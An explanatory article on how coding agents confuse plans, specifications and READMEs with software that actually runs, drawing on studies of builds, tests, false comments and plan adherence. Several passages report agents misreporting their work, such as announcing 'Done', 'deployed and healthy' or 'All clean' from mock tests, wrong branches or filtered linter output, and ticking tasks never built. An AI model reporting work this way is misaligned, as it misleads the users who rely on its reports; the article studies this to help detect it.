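# Whether language models distinguish plans and specifications from software that runs

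## The stages from plan to working software, and what a model can see of them

People now use language models such as GPT and Claude every day to write software, mostly as coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands in a loop that the model itself ends. It works in a repository, which stores a project's files and their history. Much of the text there is prose about the program, such as a README (the file that introduces the project), plans, specifications and comments in the code. A plan, written by a person or a model, describes what is to be built. A specification states what the software must do, whether or not any code does it yet. The implementation is the code meant to meet the specification.

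A README, a specification and an agent's closing message can all describe a feature in the present tense, whether or not it works. Anyone who accepts work from an agent depends on how well the model distinguishes between a feature being described and the feature working.

### Ten features, or four

In an invented example, the README of a small invoicing tool lists ten features, and someone who checks for them finds fewer at each step from plan to working software.

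| Where one counts | Features | What drops out | "The tool has ten features" |
|---|---|---|---|
| README | 10 | nothing | true of the list |
| Code in the repository | 8 | recurring invoices and bank import, which have no code | false |
| User interface | 6 | currency conversion and payment reminders, which no button or menu leads to | false |
| Running program | 5 | PDF export, which crashes | false |
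| End-to-end test | 4 | e-mail, which sends nothing | false |

The e-mail failure is the hardest to notice, because the user presses the button and sees no error, but no mail goes out. The function behind the button has the right name and accepts the right inputs, but it only returns the value "sent". Programmers call this a stub, and they often write stubs on purpose as placeholders until the real code is written. An end-to-end test uses the whole program as a user would, with its real components, so here it would include checking the recipient's inbox.

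### Seven stages and their evidence

A feature can be planned, specified, written, built without error, run, tested under stated conditions, or delivered in a named version. A line in a roadmap is enough to show that a feature is planned, but a specification must be exact enough to check software against. Neither is evidence that any code exists. For example, "supports several currencies" is a plan, while a specification would say which day's exchange rate goes on the invoice.

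For the written stage, the evidence is in the source files, and a reader has to check what the functions do and what calls them, not just their names. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a case from the logs of real work in which an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000, then told the user to search again to see all the findings. The agent had made the edit, but the search page sent its own limit of 100 with every request, so the new default was never used.

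A build turns source code into something a machine can run, and the compiler's output shows whether it succeeded for that exact state of the files. A compiler checks the grammar of the code and, in many languages, whether the pieces fit together. A stub passes these checks as easily as the real function, and a program can build successfully and still fail when it runs. In *EvoWeb*, Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) had 14 models extend 32 web applications through ten requests each. After every request, they recorded whether the build failed and whether the page threw an error when a browser opened it. For the weakest model, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, the build failed after 2.5% of requests and the page threw an error after 36.6%. For Fable 5, one of the two leading models, the figures were 0.0% and 0.5%.

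So for the best models, on this kind of task, code that builds nearly always runs, but it doesn't always do what the user wanted. Fable 5 still failed 8.4% of the browser tests outright, mostly because data or controls were missing, values were wrong, or the styling differed from the request. The gap between building and doing what was asked is much wider in *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), a benchmark from Huawei, Beihang University and Fudan University for apps on the OpenHarmony operating system. Eight models, all working through the same agent, delivered projects that built in 94.77% to 100% of cases. Scripts then installed each app on a device and operated it, and between 48.36% and 58.39% of the tasks passed. The scoring is strict, since a task with several checks fails if any one of them does, but most of the failures were in projects that had built without error.

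A program's output is evidence that it ran on the machine that produced the output. The program may still fail on another machine if the agent installed a library and never listed it. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) tested agent-written projects in a clean environment with only the dependencies and instructions that the agent had supplied. 68.3% ran, although the prompts had asked for complete dependency lists. Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, compared three agents on fifty programming tasks in four languages and found no meaningful improvement in the newer agents. Functional tests did not detect the errors in the dependency lists.

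A test result means little unless we know which code ran, on what input, and which parts were real. Tests often replace a real component with a stand-in called a mock. In another case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent rebuilt a plugin for a coding tool and tested its start-up with a mock client. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. It hung on the next try. The mock test had never used the services that the plugin needed.

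To show that a feature has reached its users, someone has to find the right commit, a saved state of the code with its own identifier, in the place where users get the software. Yang and colleagues found an agent that merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a server and reported "Done". It had pushed to a branch in the main repository, but the change under review was in a contributor's copy. Another agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that showed an older commit, because the old process was still running.

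Evidence that software works also goes out of date, because the next edit makes a new version. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models build up features in existing repositories over successive requests, and kept rechecking requirements that had already passed. Of the requirements that were rechecked after passing, 11.4% later failed. Similarly, the invoicing tool's four working features are known to work only in one commit.

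### What reaches the model

A language model only takes in and produces text. The program around it, called the harness, carries out the model's requests, returns the results and manages what the model reads. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for OpenAI's agent Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as running a command or reading a file. If the model makes a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of calls. The turn ends when the model produces a message instead of another tool call.

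That last message is normally the work report, the agent's account of what it did and what now works. The basic loop doesn't check this report against the facts. A message without a tool call ends the turn, even if it is wrong. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a similar stopping rule for Claude. The loop stops when Claude judges the task complete or needs more context, and the user is responsible for checking the result.

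A transcript is the full record of a session's messages, tool calls and results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes each of these to a file as it works, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 such sessions, containing 2 million tool calls, from developers of public projects who agreed to share them. More than 45% of the calls are shell commands, but most of these commands handle files and version control. A long list of commands in a transcript is therefore weak evidence that the agent ran the program.

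Plans, comments, code and test output all reach the model as text in one growing prompt. The harness marks where each piece came from, and the mark on a tool result matters most, because only a tool result records that something happened. Someone can write the comment "tested and working" without running a test, but the output of a test command exists only because the command ran.

A tool result shows that a command ran, but what else it shows depends on the command. Bolin's own example of a tool call is a command that prints a README. The result accurately records only what the file said at that moment, yet for the invoicing tool it would list all ten features in a tool result. Codex also gives the model a tool for updating its task plan, so a revised to-do list can come from a tool call too. A command can also discard important output. Yang and colleagues report a session in which the agent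 ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and formatting, and kept only the output lines containing "Checked". That left one line with the number of files and the time taken, which showed that Biome had run but not what it had found. The agent reported "All clean", and a later check found a formatting error.

### What a model can work out without running anything

A model without tools can still read code and reason about it. Stating what code will return without running it is called output prediction. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) is a standard test of this skill, built from 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. The best system at the time, GPT-4 reasoning step by step, got 81% right.

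In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) tested models on 371 longer programs, most of them from programming contests. Each program had one input that produced a shorter run and one that produced a longer run. The models had to predict the final output and the values of certain variables inside a loop and just after it. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort, the strongest of the seven settings, predicted the final output correctly in 93.0% of the shorter runs and 77.0% of the longer ones. It predicted the values in and after the loop correctly in 65.5% and 63.5% of cases. With minimum reasoning effort, the same model scored 46.2% on the final outputs of the shorter runs and about 10% on the variables. For one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for network analysis, the best setting answered 6 of 120 questions correctly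 and the other six settings answered none.

A longer input also changes the values and the path through the program, so the drop does not isolate the effect of length. Each model had one attempt per question, and the seven settings did not include GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model. A prediction that is right nine times in ten on short runs is useful for spotting a bug, but it is a poor substitute for running the program, which takes an agent one tool call.

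The tests are also easier than most real work because the model gets the complete source and the exact input. *DuET* (2026), a paper on predicting test results, distinguishes between simulating given code and deriving the intended behaviour from a description in words. A model with only the invoicing tool's README is limited to the second task, so it can infer what PDF export should produce but can't discover the crash.

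A model, however good at prediction, cannot learn from source code which library versions are on the customer's machine, whether anyone ran the tests last night, or which commit the server is running. Without tools, it has these facts only if someone puts them into the prompt, and it cannot check whether they are correct.

### Three questions to keep separate

If someone shows a model the invoicing tool's e-mail function and asks whether it sends mail, the model will very likely answer that the function is a stub. The same model might build the tool without ever pressing the e-mail button, and then report that e-mail works. This example raises three questions that have different answers: whether a model can tell the stages apart when asked, whether it looks for the evidence while it works, and whether its report states the stage that the evidence supports.

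Yang and colleagues measured fairly directly whether a model can tell the stages apart. They gave GPT-6 Astra 419 work reports, each with the transcript up to that point, and asked in one sentence whether it could find unfaithful claims, meaning claims that contradict the records or go beyond them. It flagged about 60% of those the researchers had marked. A detector built on the same model, which compares each claim with the records using a list of typical errors as a guide, caught 87%. This suggests the model has most of the ability to find such claims, but does not use all of it when given only a simple request.

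Whether a model looks for evidence seems to be more a matter of habit, which varies between models. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) logged whether agents ever ran the demonstration script of the program they had just written. Sonnet 4.6 did so in every trial, Haiku 4.5 in 80%, GPT-5 in 53%, and Gemini Flash in none. Some of these models are now old, but Feng and colleagues, who studied 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra, still count failure to check what the user would see as one of the common gaps.

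Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the 435 reports they sampled. A report can state the right stage without being long or heavily hedged. For the plugin that hung, they suggest a report that gives the 19-millisecond result, names the mock client, and says that start-up in the real tool still needs to be checked.

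## Finding out what a repository really contains

A coding job usually starts with reading. An agent that has to extend the invoicing tool must first work out which of its ten features exist, using a README, comments and source files that conflict. If it relies on the README, it may plan a change to the bank import, which has no code, or skip work on PDF export because it seems to exist already.

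### How often description and code disagree

Such disagreements are common even in well-kept projects. In *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2026) examined 1,991 documented functions from 20 popular open-source projects in four programming languages. They confirmed that in 211 of them, about 11%, the code conflicts with the documentation or lacks something the documentation describes. The true share is probably higher, because they inspected only the functions their tool had flagged.

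These functions contained 352 separate errors. In 47% of the errors, the code does something different from what the documentation describes. For example, one function in Hoppscotch, a tool for developers, is documented as returning the highest index plus one, but it returns just the highest index. Another 30% were features that the documentation describes but the code lacks. Often you can't tell which is wrong by comparing the documentation with the code, so an agent that rewrites the documentation to match the code may turn a bug into official behaviour.

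READMEs go out of date because developers change the code without changing the README. In *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied 25,511 pull requests (proposed changes that maintainers review before accepting) in 714 popular repositories. Fewer than 1% of pull requests in normal development include a README update, but this alone doesn't show neglect, because most changes don't need one. The researchers therefore built a tool in which a language model reads a pull request and recommends README passages to revise. In 20 repositories, they examined recommendations that seemed to match a later README edit, for pull requests that had left the README unchanged. Of these recommendations, 21.5% pointed to an update that the developers had overlooked, or 6.1% on the strictest reading. These percentages don't measure what share of READMEs is wrong today.

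An outdated README can mislead users for months. In February 2023, a change at YouTube broke youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos. The developers fixed the fault on the main branch the next day but published no new release. The update command in the README still fetched the release from December 2021 and reported that the program was up to date. Gao and colleagues recount that users opened 670 issues in the next three and a half months, 518 of them about this failure. An agent that read only the main branch would have found the fix and wrongly concluded that users had it.

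### What false comments do to a model's reading

In *CODECRASH*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models read code that contains false text. The models had to predict outputs for the 800 synthetic functions from CRUXEval and for 479 questions about human-written solutions to programming problems. The researchers first removed the comments and measured how often each model was right. Then they added false text that doesn't change the function's result, ran the altered programs to check them, and tested the models again.

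They added the false text in three forms:

- General comments at loops, conditions, return statements and similar places, for instance a remark that a loop is redundant.
- Print statements with the same kind of message, which the program would display when it ran.
- Hint comments, which are plausible but wrong about what the function does or returns.

GPT-4o wrote these texts, and the researchers checked that they were false. The 17 models came from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families. Each model answered once straight away and once after working through the program step by step. The table shows how much of its clean-code accuracy each model lost.

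| False text | Average, straight away | Average, step by step | GPT-4o, straight away | GPT-4o, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General comments | 24.1% | 14.9% | 19.3% | 5.0% |
| Print statements | 23.6% | 19.6% | 19.7% | 5.6% |
| Hint comments | 19.7% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 1.4% |

On the human-written programs, general comments lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 64.5% to 45.7% when it answered directly, and from 94.4% to 87.5% when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning therefore prevented much of the loss, though less of it for weaker models. Print statements lowered accuracy the most in step-by-step answers because models tended to include the printed messages in their explanation of the program.

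One of GPT-4o's wrong answers involved a function that adds the items in its inputs as keys to a dictionary, a structure that stores values under keys. One false comment described the adding step as having no effect, and another described the function as always returning an empty dictionary. GPT-4o went through the code step by step and arrived at the correct contents, but then contradicted its own trace by concluding that the adding step had no effect. It never mentioned the comments in its written reasoning, so someone checking that reasoning would not have seen where the error came from.

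Telling models to ignore comments barely helped when they answered straight away. GPT-4o's score, for example, rose from 45.7% to 45.9%. When models answered step by step, the instruction raised DeepSeek-V3's score from about 70% to 82%, still below its 92% on the clean code.

Lam and colleagues also tested models that reason at length before they answer. General comments lowered these models' scores by 3 to 12 percentage points, but the effect of hint comments varied widely. On the human-written programs, hints lowered the score of o3-mini at its high setting by 28 points and that of DeepSeek-R1 by less than one. QwQ-32B's score also fell very little, but in 4 of the 479 cases the model produced more than 32,000 tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. In the case that the researchers traced, it computed the right answer early, but the hint led it to recheck that answer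 repeatedly, and it ended by writing "Hmm" thousands of times.

Names in code also work as descriptions. When the researchers replaced the meaningful names in the human-written programs with neutral placeholders, accuracy fell by 8.2 points on average, and by almost 17 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This shows that these models were relying on names to work out what code does, though not that a misleading name does as much harm as a misleading comment.

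The effect may be smaller in ordinary work. Few real projects have a false comment at every loop, and in a separate test the harm grew with the density of the comments. The models in the study also couldn't run the code, as a coding agent can. Those models are old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on models from 2026, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown. The abstract of the final version, *CodeCrash*, gives an average loss of 23.2%, or 13.8% with step-by-step reasoning. These figures are close to a weighted average in the earlier version, where half the weight falls on scrambled code, so they shouldn't be read as the effect of false text alone.

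The closest recent work is about writing code. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) gave models comments for the code they were about to write. Correct comments raised the rate of first-attempt solutions by 17.2% on average. Comments that described a wrong solution made no difference, and comments about a different problem lowered the rate by 20.8%. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that models trained to repair bugs did the same or slightly worse with comments generated from the buggy code. In both studies, comments describing incorrect code did not help, but they did much less harm than false descriptions did in output prediction.

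### Asking a model to find the mismatches

A model that doesn't report a false statement while working may still find it when asked to check. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on programming tasks with faulty descriptions. Some descriptions contained a false comment or hint, like those Lam and colleagues used, and others lacked necessary information. The models reported the fault in 12% to 57% of cases without a prompt to check, and in 46% to 81% with one. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 23% to 81%. The averages combine false and missing information, but the increase is large enough to make an explicit request worthwhile.

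Language models asked to find inconsistencies between a function and its documentation can raise many false alarms. With the ordinary prompts that Xu and colleagues tried first, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 90% to 97% of functions, and GPT-4.1 flagged 82% to 91%. On a smaller set of 52 functions, which two of the researchers had labelled in advance, these prompts caught every function with a real error, but only about one flag in eight was right.

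Many of the flags concerned details of the code that the documentation leaves out, which is normal because documentation is supposed to be shorter than code. Telling the model not to report such omissions didn't reduce the number of flags, but giving it a fixed answer format did. The model first summarises the documentation and the code, then answers a separate yes-or-no question about each kind of mismatch: something described but not implemented, something that conflicts, and something in the code that the documentation doesn't mention. An ordinary program then discards the answer to the third question.

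With this form, the tool flagged 17% of the 1,991 functions, and 63% of the flagged functions had a real error. Among the 52 labelled functions, it found 71% of those with errors. This last figure is rough because the reported rates imply that only six or seven of the 52 had errors.

About a third of the remaining false alarms arose because the model had only one function at a time to check. In Requests, a Python library for web access, the documentation of one function describes printing bug information as JSON, a common data format. The function prints the output of another function, `info()`. The model didn't have the code for `info()`, so it flagged a mismatch. Most real features span several functions, so an agent checking a README needs to read the functions that the code calls before it reports a mismatch.

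C4RLLaMA, a model trained to detect mismatches between documentation and code, did worse on real code than on a standard dataset that pairs documentation with code from a different version of the same project. In tests by Xu and colleagues, 83% of a sample of its flags on the dataset were right. On 500 real Java functions, it flagged every function, and about 8% of a sample of those flags were right. A good score on constructed mismatches is therefore weak evidence that a tool will help with a real repository.

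Models make similar mistakes when they judge code against a specification. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) used more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the code met the written requirement. The models often rejected correct code and sometimes accepted buggy code. They made more wrong judgements when they were also asked for an explanation and a repair.

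A more elaborate prompt helped Xu and colleagues but hurt here, probably because the form in *DocPrism* has a separate place for harmless objections, which a program can then delete. Asking for a justification and a repair gives the model more opportunity to find fault and nowhere to put minor remarks. Jin and Chen propose checking the model's objections by running both the original code and the model's corrected version against tests.

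One can also produce a new description from the code and test it, instead of judging existing documentation. Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026), in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, count documentation as equivalent to a function if a model can rebuild the function from it, given the rest of the file. Accurate documentation can fail this test. In one of their examples, a four-line function is documented as "Soft breaks", which is true, but a model that tried to rebuild the function from it wrote something different. Their tool compares the rebuilt function with the original, lists the differences, revises the documentation and tries again, up to five times by default.

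The researchers ran tests and confirmed that this produced equivalent documentation for 53.4% of functions. Models predicted the functions' outputs with 12.8% to 24.5% higher accuracy using this documentation than using the developers' own or a simpler tool's. For an agent new to a repository, a description made this way is safer than an old README, but it covers only what the code does. It would accurately describe the invoicing tool's e-mail function as returning "sent", but someone would still have to notice that no mail goes out. In the comparison step, the model is also told to ignore errors that the code doesn't raise on purpose, so the description could omit the crash in PDF export.

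### A database with all the right parts

Vagabond Research's *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code* (March 2026) examines a repository in which almost everything looked right. A developer had used a language model to rewrite SQLite, a widely used database engine, in the programming language Rust. The result had 576,000 lines of code in 625 files, 3.7 times as much code as SQLite. Its README listed support for several simultaneous writers, compatibility with SQLite's files, and an interface that could replace SQLite's directly. The modules had the names one would expect in a database engine. The code compiled, passed all its tests, and read and wrote the correct file format.

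The article compares SQLite with the rewrite using one benchmark program, compiled against both with the same settings, queries and 100-row table. SQLite took 0.09 milliseconds to look up rows by primary key (the column that identifies each row), and the rewrite took 1,815.43 milliseconds, 20,171 times as long.

A database normally finds a row by its key with a B-tree, a sorted structure that leads to the right row in a few steps. The rewrite has a B-tree with a working search function. But the query planner, which chooses how to run a query, uses that function only when the query refers to the key by one of three built-in names, such as "rowid". Most developers give the column their own name, such as "id". The rewrite records that "id" is the primary key, but the planner never checks that record, so the program reads the whole table for each lookup. A hundred lookups then take 10,000 comparisons,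 where the B-tree would need about 700 steps.

That difference accounts for a factor of about 14, so most of the slowdown must have other causes. Inserting rows in a single batch, which involves no lookup, took 298 times as long as in SQLite. The article lists several causes, including copying the parsed query and recompiling it every time it runs. The 20,171-fold slowdown is therefore the combined effect of many faults, of which the unused B-tree search is the easiest to describe.

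Several reasonable checks would have missed the problem. A search of the files finds the B-tree. A check for uncalled functions finds nothing wrong, because a query that uses "rowid" does call the search function. A test that only checks whether the query returns the right row passes, because the query is slow but correct. Running an ordinary operation on both the rewrite and the original and comparing the times exposed the fault. The author then read only the parts of the source that the results pointed to, which made 576,000 lines manageable.

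The benchmark also confirmed part of the README, since the same C program worked with both libraries, at least for the functions it used. It gave no evidence about simultaneous writers. We can't tell from a single project how often such faults occur, but they are familiar enough that *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a classification of failures by coding agents, has categories for code that nothing calls and for misleading documentation.

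### Taking stock before changing anything

A person or an agent can find out in four steps which of the invoicing tool's ten features the repository really contains. They start with all ten and strike out those that fail a check.

1. List the claimed features. Take them from the README, the specification, the menus and the command-line help, and note where each claim comes from. Each entry should be specific enough to check, such as "sends the invoice as a PDF to the customer's address". This takes minutes, and a model can draft the list. It misses features that nobody wrote down, and it gives no evidence that any of the ten exists.

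2. Find the code for each feature and read what the functions do. A text search takes seconds, and here it shows that recurring invoices and bank import have no code. Reading takes longer, but it may reveal early on that the e-mail function is a stub. If a model does the reading, it is safer to give it a copy without comments, which a parser can produce automatically, than to tell it to ignore them. The original should stay available, because a true comment can explain things that the code doesn't show. Having a model compare every function with its documentation is expensive mainly because of the false alarms. The tool by Xu and colleagues needed about 22 seconds per function, but people needed 5 to 15 minutes to check each flagged one. For the 337 functions it flagged, that comes to between 28 and 84 hours. This step also misses code under an unexpected name, and it doesn't show whether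 a user can reach the code.

3. Trace the path from the user to the code. Start from the button, command or query that a user would use and follow the calls inward. In the invoicing tool, this shows that no button or menu leads to currency conversion or payment reminders. Programming tools can list a function's callers in seconds, but following a whole path through a large program can take hours. Starting from the function and asking whether anything calls it is quicker, but in the SQLite rewrite the answer would have been yes. Tracing by reading can also go wrong in the other direction. Some programs choose which function to call only while they run, for example from a name in a settings file, so code that looks unused may be in use.

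4. Run the feature and check its effect. This usually costs the most to set up, because the program needs its libraries, realistic data and a place where mistakes do no harm, such as a test mailbox. It exposes the crash in PDF export and, if someone looks in the mailbox, the e-mail stub. If the software replaces something older, running both on the same input gives a standard to compare with, for speed as well as results. A run covers only the inputs and conditions that someone tried. A test with 100 rows and one user can't show how the program behaves with a million rows or ten users.

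An agent doesn't need to do all of this for every feature before making a small change. If a request concerns only PDF export, the agent can run the export first, see the crash, and then read the code along that path. It can leave the other nine features marked as unchecked.

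## Writing plans and specifications that are not taken for finished work

Once an agent or its user knows what the invoicing tool contains, someone writes down what should change. The sentence "The tool e-mails each invoice to the customer" may then appear with the same wording in a plan, a specification and notes on the existing code. An agent that reads it may mistake a planned feature for a finished one, or mistake a description of existing code for an instruction to build that code again.

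### How plans enter a coding job

A plan often starts in the user's request. Many coding tools also offer a planning mode, in which the agent reads the repository and proposes a plan before it edits anything. The agent may keep a task list and tick off items as it works.

In specification-driven development, the plan is stored as files in the repository. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, describes the method as writing a specification before coding with AI and treating it as the source of truth for both people and the model. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* presents the method as a remedy for generated code that looks right but doesn't quite work. GitHub's toolkit divides a job into specification, plan, tasks and implementation, and each phase produces a Markdown file for the next, according to GitHub's *Spec Kit*. Amazon's code editor, Kiro, uses three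 files, for requirements, design and tasks. Each requirement has acceptance criteria of the form "given, when, then", and each task lists the numbers of the requirements it serves.

Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, distinguishes three levels of working from a specification by what happens to it after the task is done. In spec-first work, the specification serves only that task. In spec-anchored work, people keep it and revise it whenever the feature changes. In spec-as-source work, people edit only the specification and a model regenerates the code. She found that it is often unclear which level a tool is meant for. GitHub, for example, describes specifications as "living, executable artifacts", but its Spec Kit tool creates a new branch for each one, which suggested to her that a specification lasts only as long as one change.

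A maintained specification should match the program, while one written for a single finished task is an old plan. The two can look identical to someone who finds the file a year later. "Executable" is also a loose word for a specification, since a model has to read the text and write code from it. Böckeler got different code from the same specification on different runs of Tessl, a tool that generates code files from specifications.

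### Planned work taken as built, and built work taken as planned

dataStone's *spec-kit-verify-tasks*, an extension for Spec Kit, has a name for a ticked task that nobody implemented: a phantom completion. The company puts the rate at about one in 277 tasks but doesn't explain how it arrived at this, so the figure is little better than an anecdote.

A tick on an unfinished task causes most harm when someone relies on it. In an example from Kiro's documentation, a user resumes an old to-do list, and the agent reports that the first three tasks are complete, then starts the fourth. If one of those ticks were false, the agent would be building on code that doesn't exist. Kiro's guide to specifications warns users that they will probably still have to review and test the code for a task marked "Task completed".

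The word "verified" can be just as ambiguous. In *Completion & Verification*, a page from a workshop on Kiro, the agent finishes all tasks and verifies the code against the requirements. The participants set up and run the application only after this, to make sure everything works, although the front end had already been running on a development server.

Böckeler describes the opposite mistake from her own use of Spec Kit. She asked for a window summarising data from an existing dashboard, a feature that relied on a lot of existing code. During planning, the agent researched that code and wrote notes on its classes, the units that bundle data with the functions that use it. Later the agent treated these notes as a new specification and generated the classes again, creating duplicates, even though the notes described the classes as already existing. This is one person's experience with a version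 from September 2025, so we can't tell from it how common the mistake is now.

An agent could also rebuild finished features if it trusted a to-do list on which completed tasks had not been ticked off. In the forum thread *Cursor keeps ignoring its own To-Do list*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports that the agent never marked finished tasks as complete and that the list grew to more than 60 items. Someone replied that this is a known issue in Cursor's planning mode.

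### Whether agents carry out their plans

Even an honest plan is a poor guide to what an agent did, because agents often depart from their plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan for each task and then attempt it with the plan in their prompt. The harness did not force them to follow the plan. The tasks came from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source software projects.

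The researchers used a fixed program to compare each plan with the actions in the transcript. The program drops any text that doesn't call for an action, then looks for an action that fits each remaining step in purpose and target. A run keeps its declared structure only if every step has a match and the matches come in the planned order, though other actions can come between them. In a simulated household, one plan began with going to the countertop and taking a mug. The agent had to visit two countertops to find the mug, but the run still counted as following the plan. The program ignores whether an action succeeded, so a failed edit can match a planned edit.

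This table shows the share of SWE-bench runs that kept the declared structure:

| Steps in the plan | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plans | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| Under 4 | 33.4% | 47.9% | 33.3% |
| 4–5 | 25.6% | 22.3% | 13.3% |
| 6–7 | 15.5% | 13.6% | 4.1% |
| 8–10 | 21.2% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| Over 10 | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

The figures for the longest plans are less certain, and DeepSeek's 21.2% varied widely between repetitions. The abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% across three benchmarks, which does not include Gemma's 12.1%.

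Part of the decline with length follows from the rule, because a single missing step fails the whole run. An agent with an independent 75% chance of carrying out each step would complete 24% of five-step plans and 6% of ten-step plans. The measure is also rough. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed on only 71, and the program agreed with each person about as often as they agreed with each other. The results therefore support the conclusion that these agents often skip or reorder steps, but they do not establish a precise rate.

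Putting the plan in the prompt did little to improve success on SWE-bench. DeepSeek solved 36.0% of issues with a plan and 38.4% without one, Gemma 12.6% and 12.7%, and Qwen 22.3% and 17.9%. The rates rose to 41.5% for DeepSeek, 25.7% for Gemma and 31.3% for Qwen when the model instead chose one of four kinds of plan and a program built for that kind controlled the order of the work. Some of this gain may come from extra attempts, since one of the four programs tries several plans and keeps the best result.

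On the household tasks, another model's rating of a plan's quality was almost uncorrelated with whether the agent succeeded.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied plans that the agent receives in its standing instructions. They analysed 21,120 transcripts from SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, make up the compliance score:

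- Phase compliance is the share of planned phases that occur at least once.
- Order compliance is the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- Phase fidelity falls below 1 when the agent adds kinds of work that the plan doesn't contain. With four planned phases and one extra, it is 4/5.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores for phases, order and fidelity, which is the cube root of their product. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits without any tests gets 0.5 for phases, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, or 0.63 overall. An agent that does all four phases but writes the reproducing test before reading the code gets 0.75 for order and 0.91 overall.

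The researchers then changed the plan and counted how many issues the agents solved.

| Change to the standard plan | Effect on issues solved |
|---|---|
| No plan at all | Fewer for all four models, with only small drops for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| No reproducing test | Fewer for all four models |
| No validation | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Run the project's existing tests as well | Slightly fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a larger drop for DeepSeek-V3 |
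| Summarise the changes at the end | Little change, except for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch before reproducing the bug | 196 instead of 191 for DeepSeek-V3, somewhat fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| Repeat the plan every five steps | More for all four models |

Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. DeepSeek-R1's results are weak evidence for this, because under several changed plans the model kept producing tool calls in the wrong format. It did so on 349 of the 497 issues when the plan left out the reproduction phase. Results also varied between identical runs. When the researchers kept only issues with a consistent outcome under the standard plan, the small gain for DeepSeek-V3 disappeared, but the benefit of reminders remained.

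In both studies, the models are small or old compared with the best current ones, so the rates may not carry over.

### When a departure misleads

Departing from a plan can be the right decision. GPT-5 mini often skipped writing a test to reproduce the issue when the issue was easy, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. As a result, it followed the plan slightly more closely in failed runs than in successful ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

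Each model also solved some issues only when it had no plan. After Liu and colleagues allowed for random variation, between 4 and 16 such issues remained per model. The transcripts showed that, under the standard plan, the model had written an incorrect test to reproduce the issue and then kept changing its patch to pass it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The model may have known some of these fixes from its training data, but an incorrect test would still be a good reason to depart from the plan.

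Suppose the plan for the invoicing tool calls for a queue that stores outgoing e-mails and retries failed ones. The agent finds that the mail service already does this, so it sends messages directly, which works and saves some code. But someone who later reads the plan as a record of what was built may look for the queue, or assume that the tool itself retries failed messages. The agent could prevent this by adding a line under the original step: "Not built. The mail service handles retries." Neither study measured how often agents make such corrections.

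### Writing the difference down

The most direct remedy is to give every item a status with more than two values. *Tasks*, the documentation of a small plugin for Claude Code, gives each task three fields. "Status" records whether someone has written the code, "wired" whether a user can reach it, and "verified" whether it has passed an end-to-end test. A summary counts the tasks in each state. For the invoicing tool's ten features, it would show 8 completed, 6 wired and 4 verified, where an ordinary checklist might show 8 ticks. The documentation offers no evidence that agents fill in the fields more accurately than they tick boxes, but a false entry is easier to check because it is more specific.

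Intentions and results can also go into separate files. dataStone's extension keeps the task list as the statement of intent and writes its findings to a report. For each ticked task, it checks whether the files exist, have changed, contain the expected names and are used by other code. A model then reads the code to look for stubs. The invoicing tool's e-mail function would pass every check except perhaps the last. If someone repairs a flagged item, the original verdict stays in the report.

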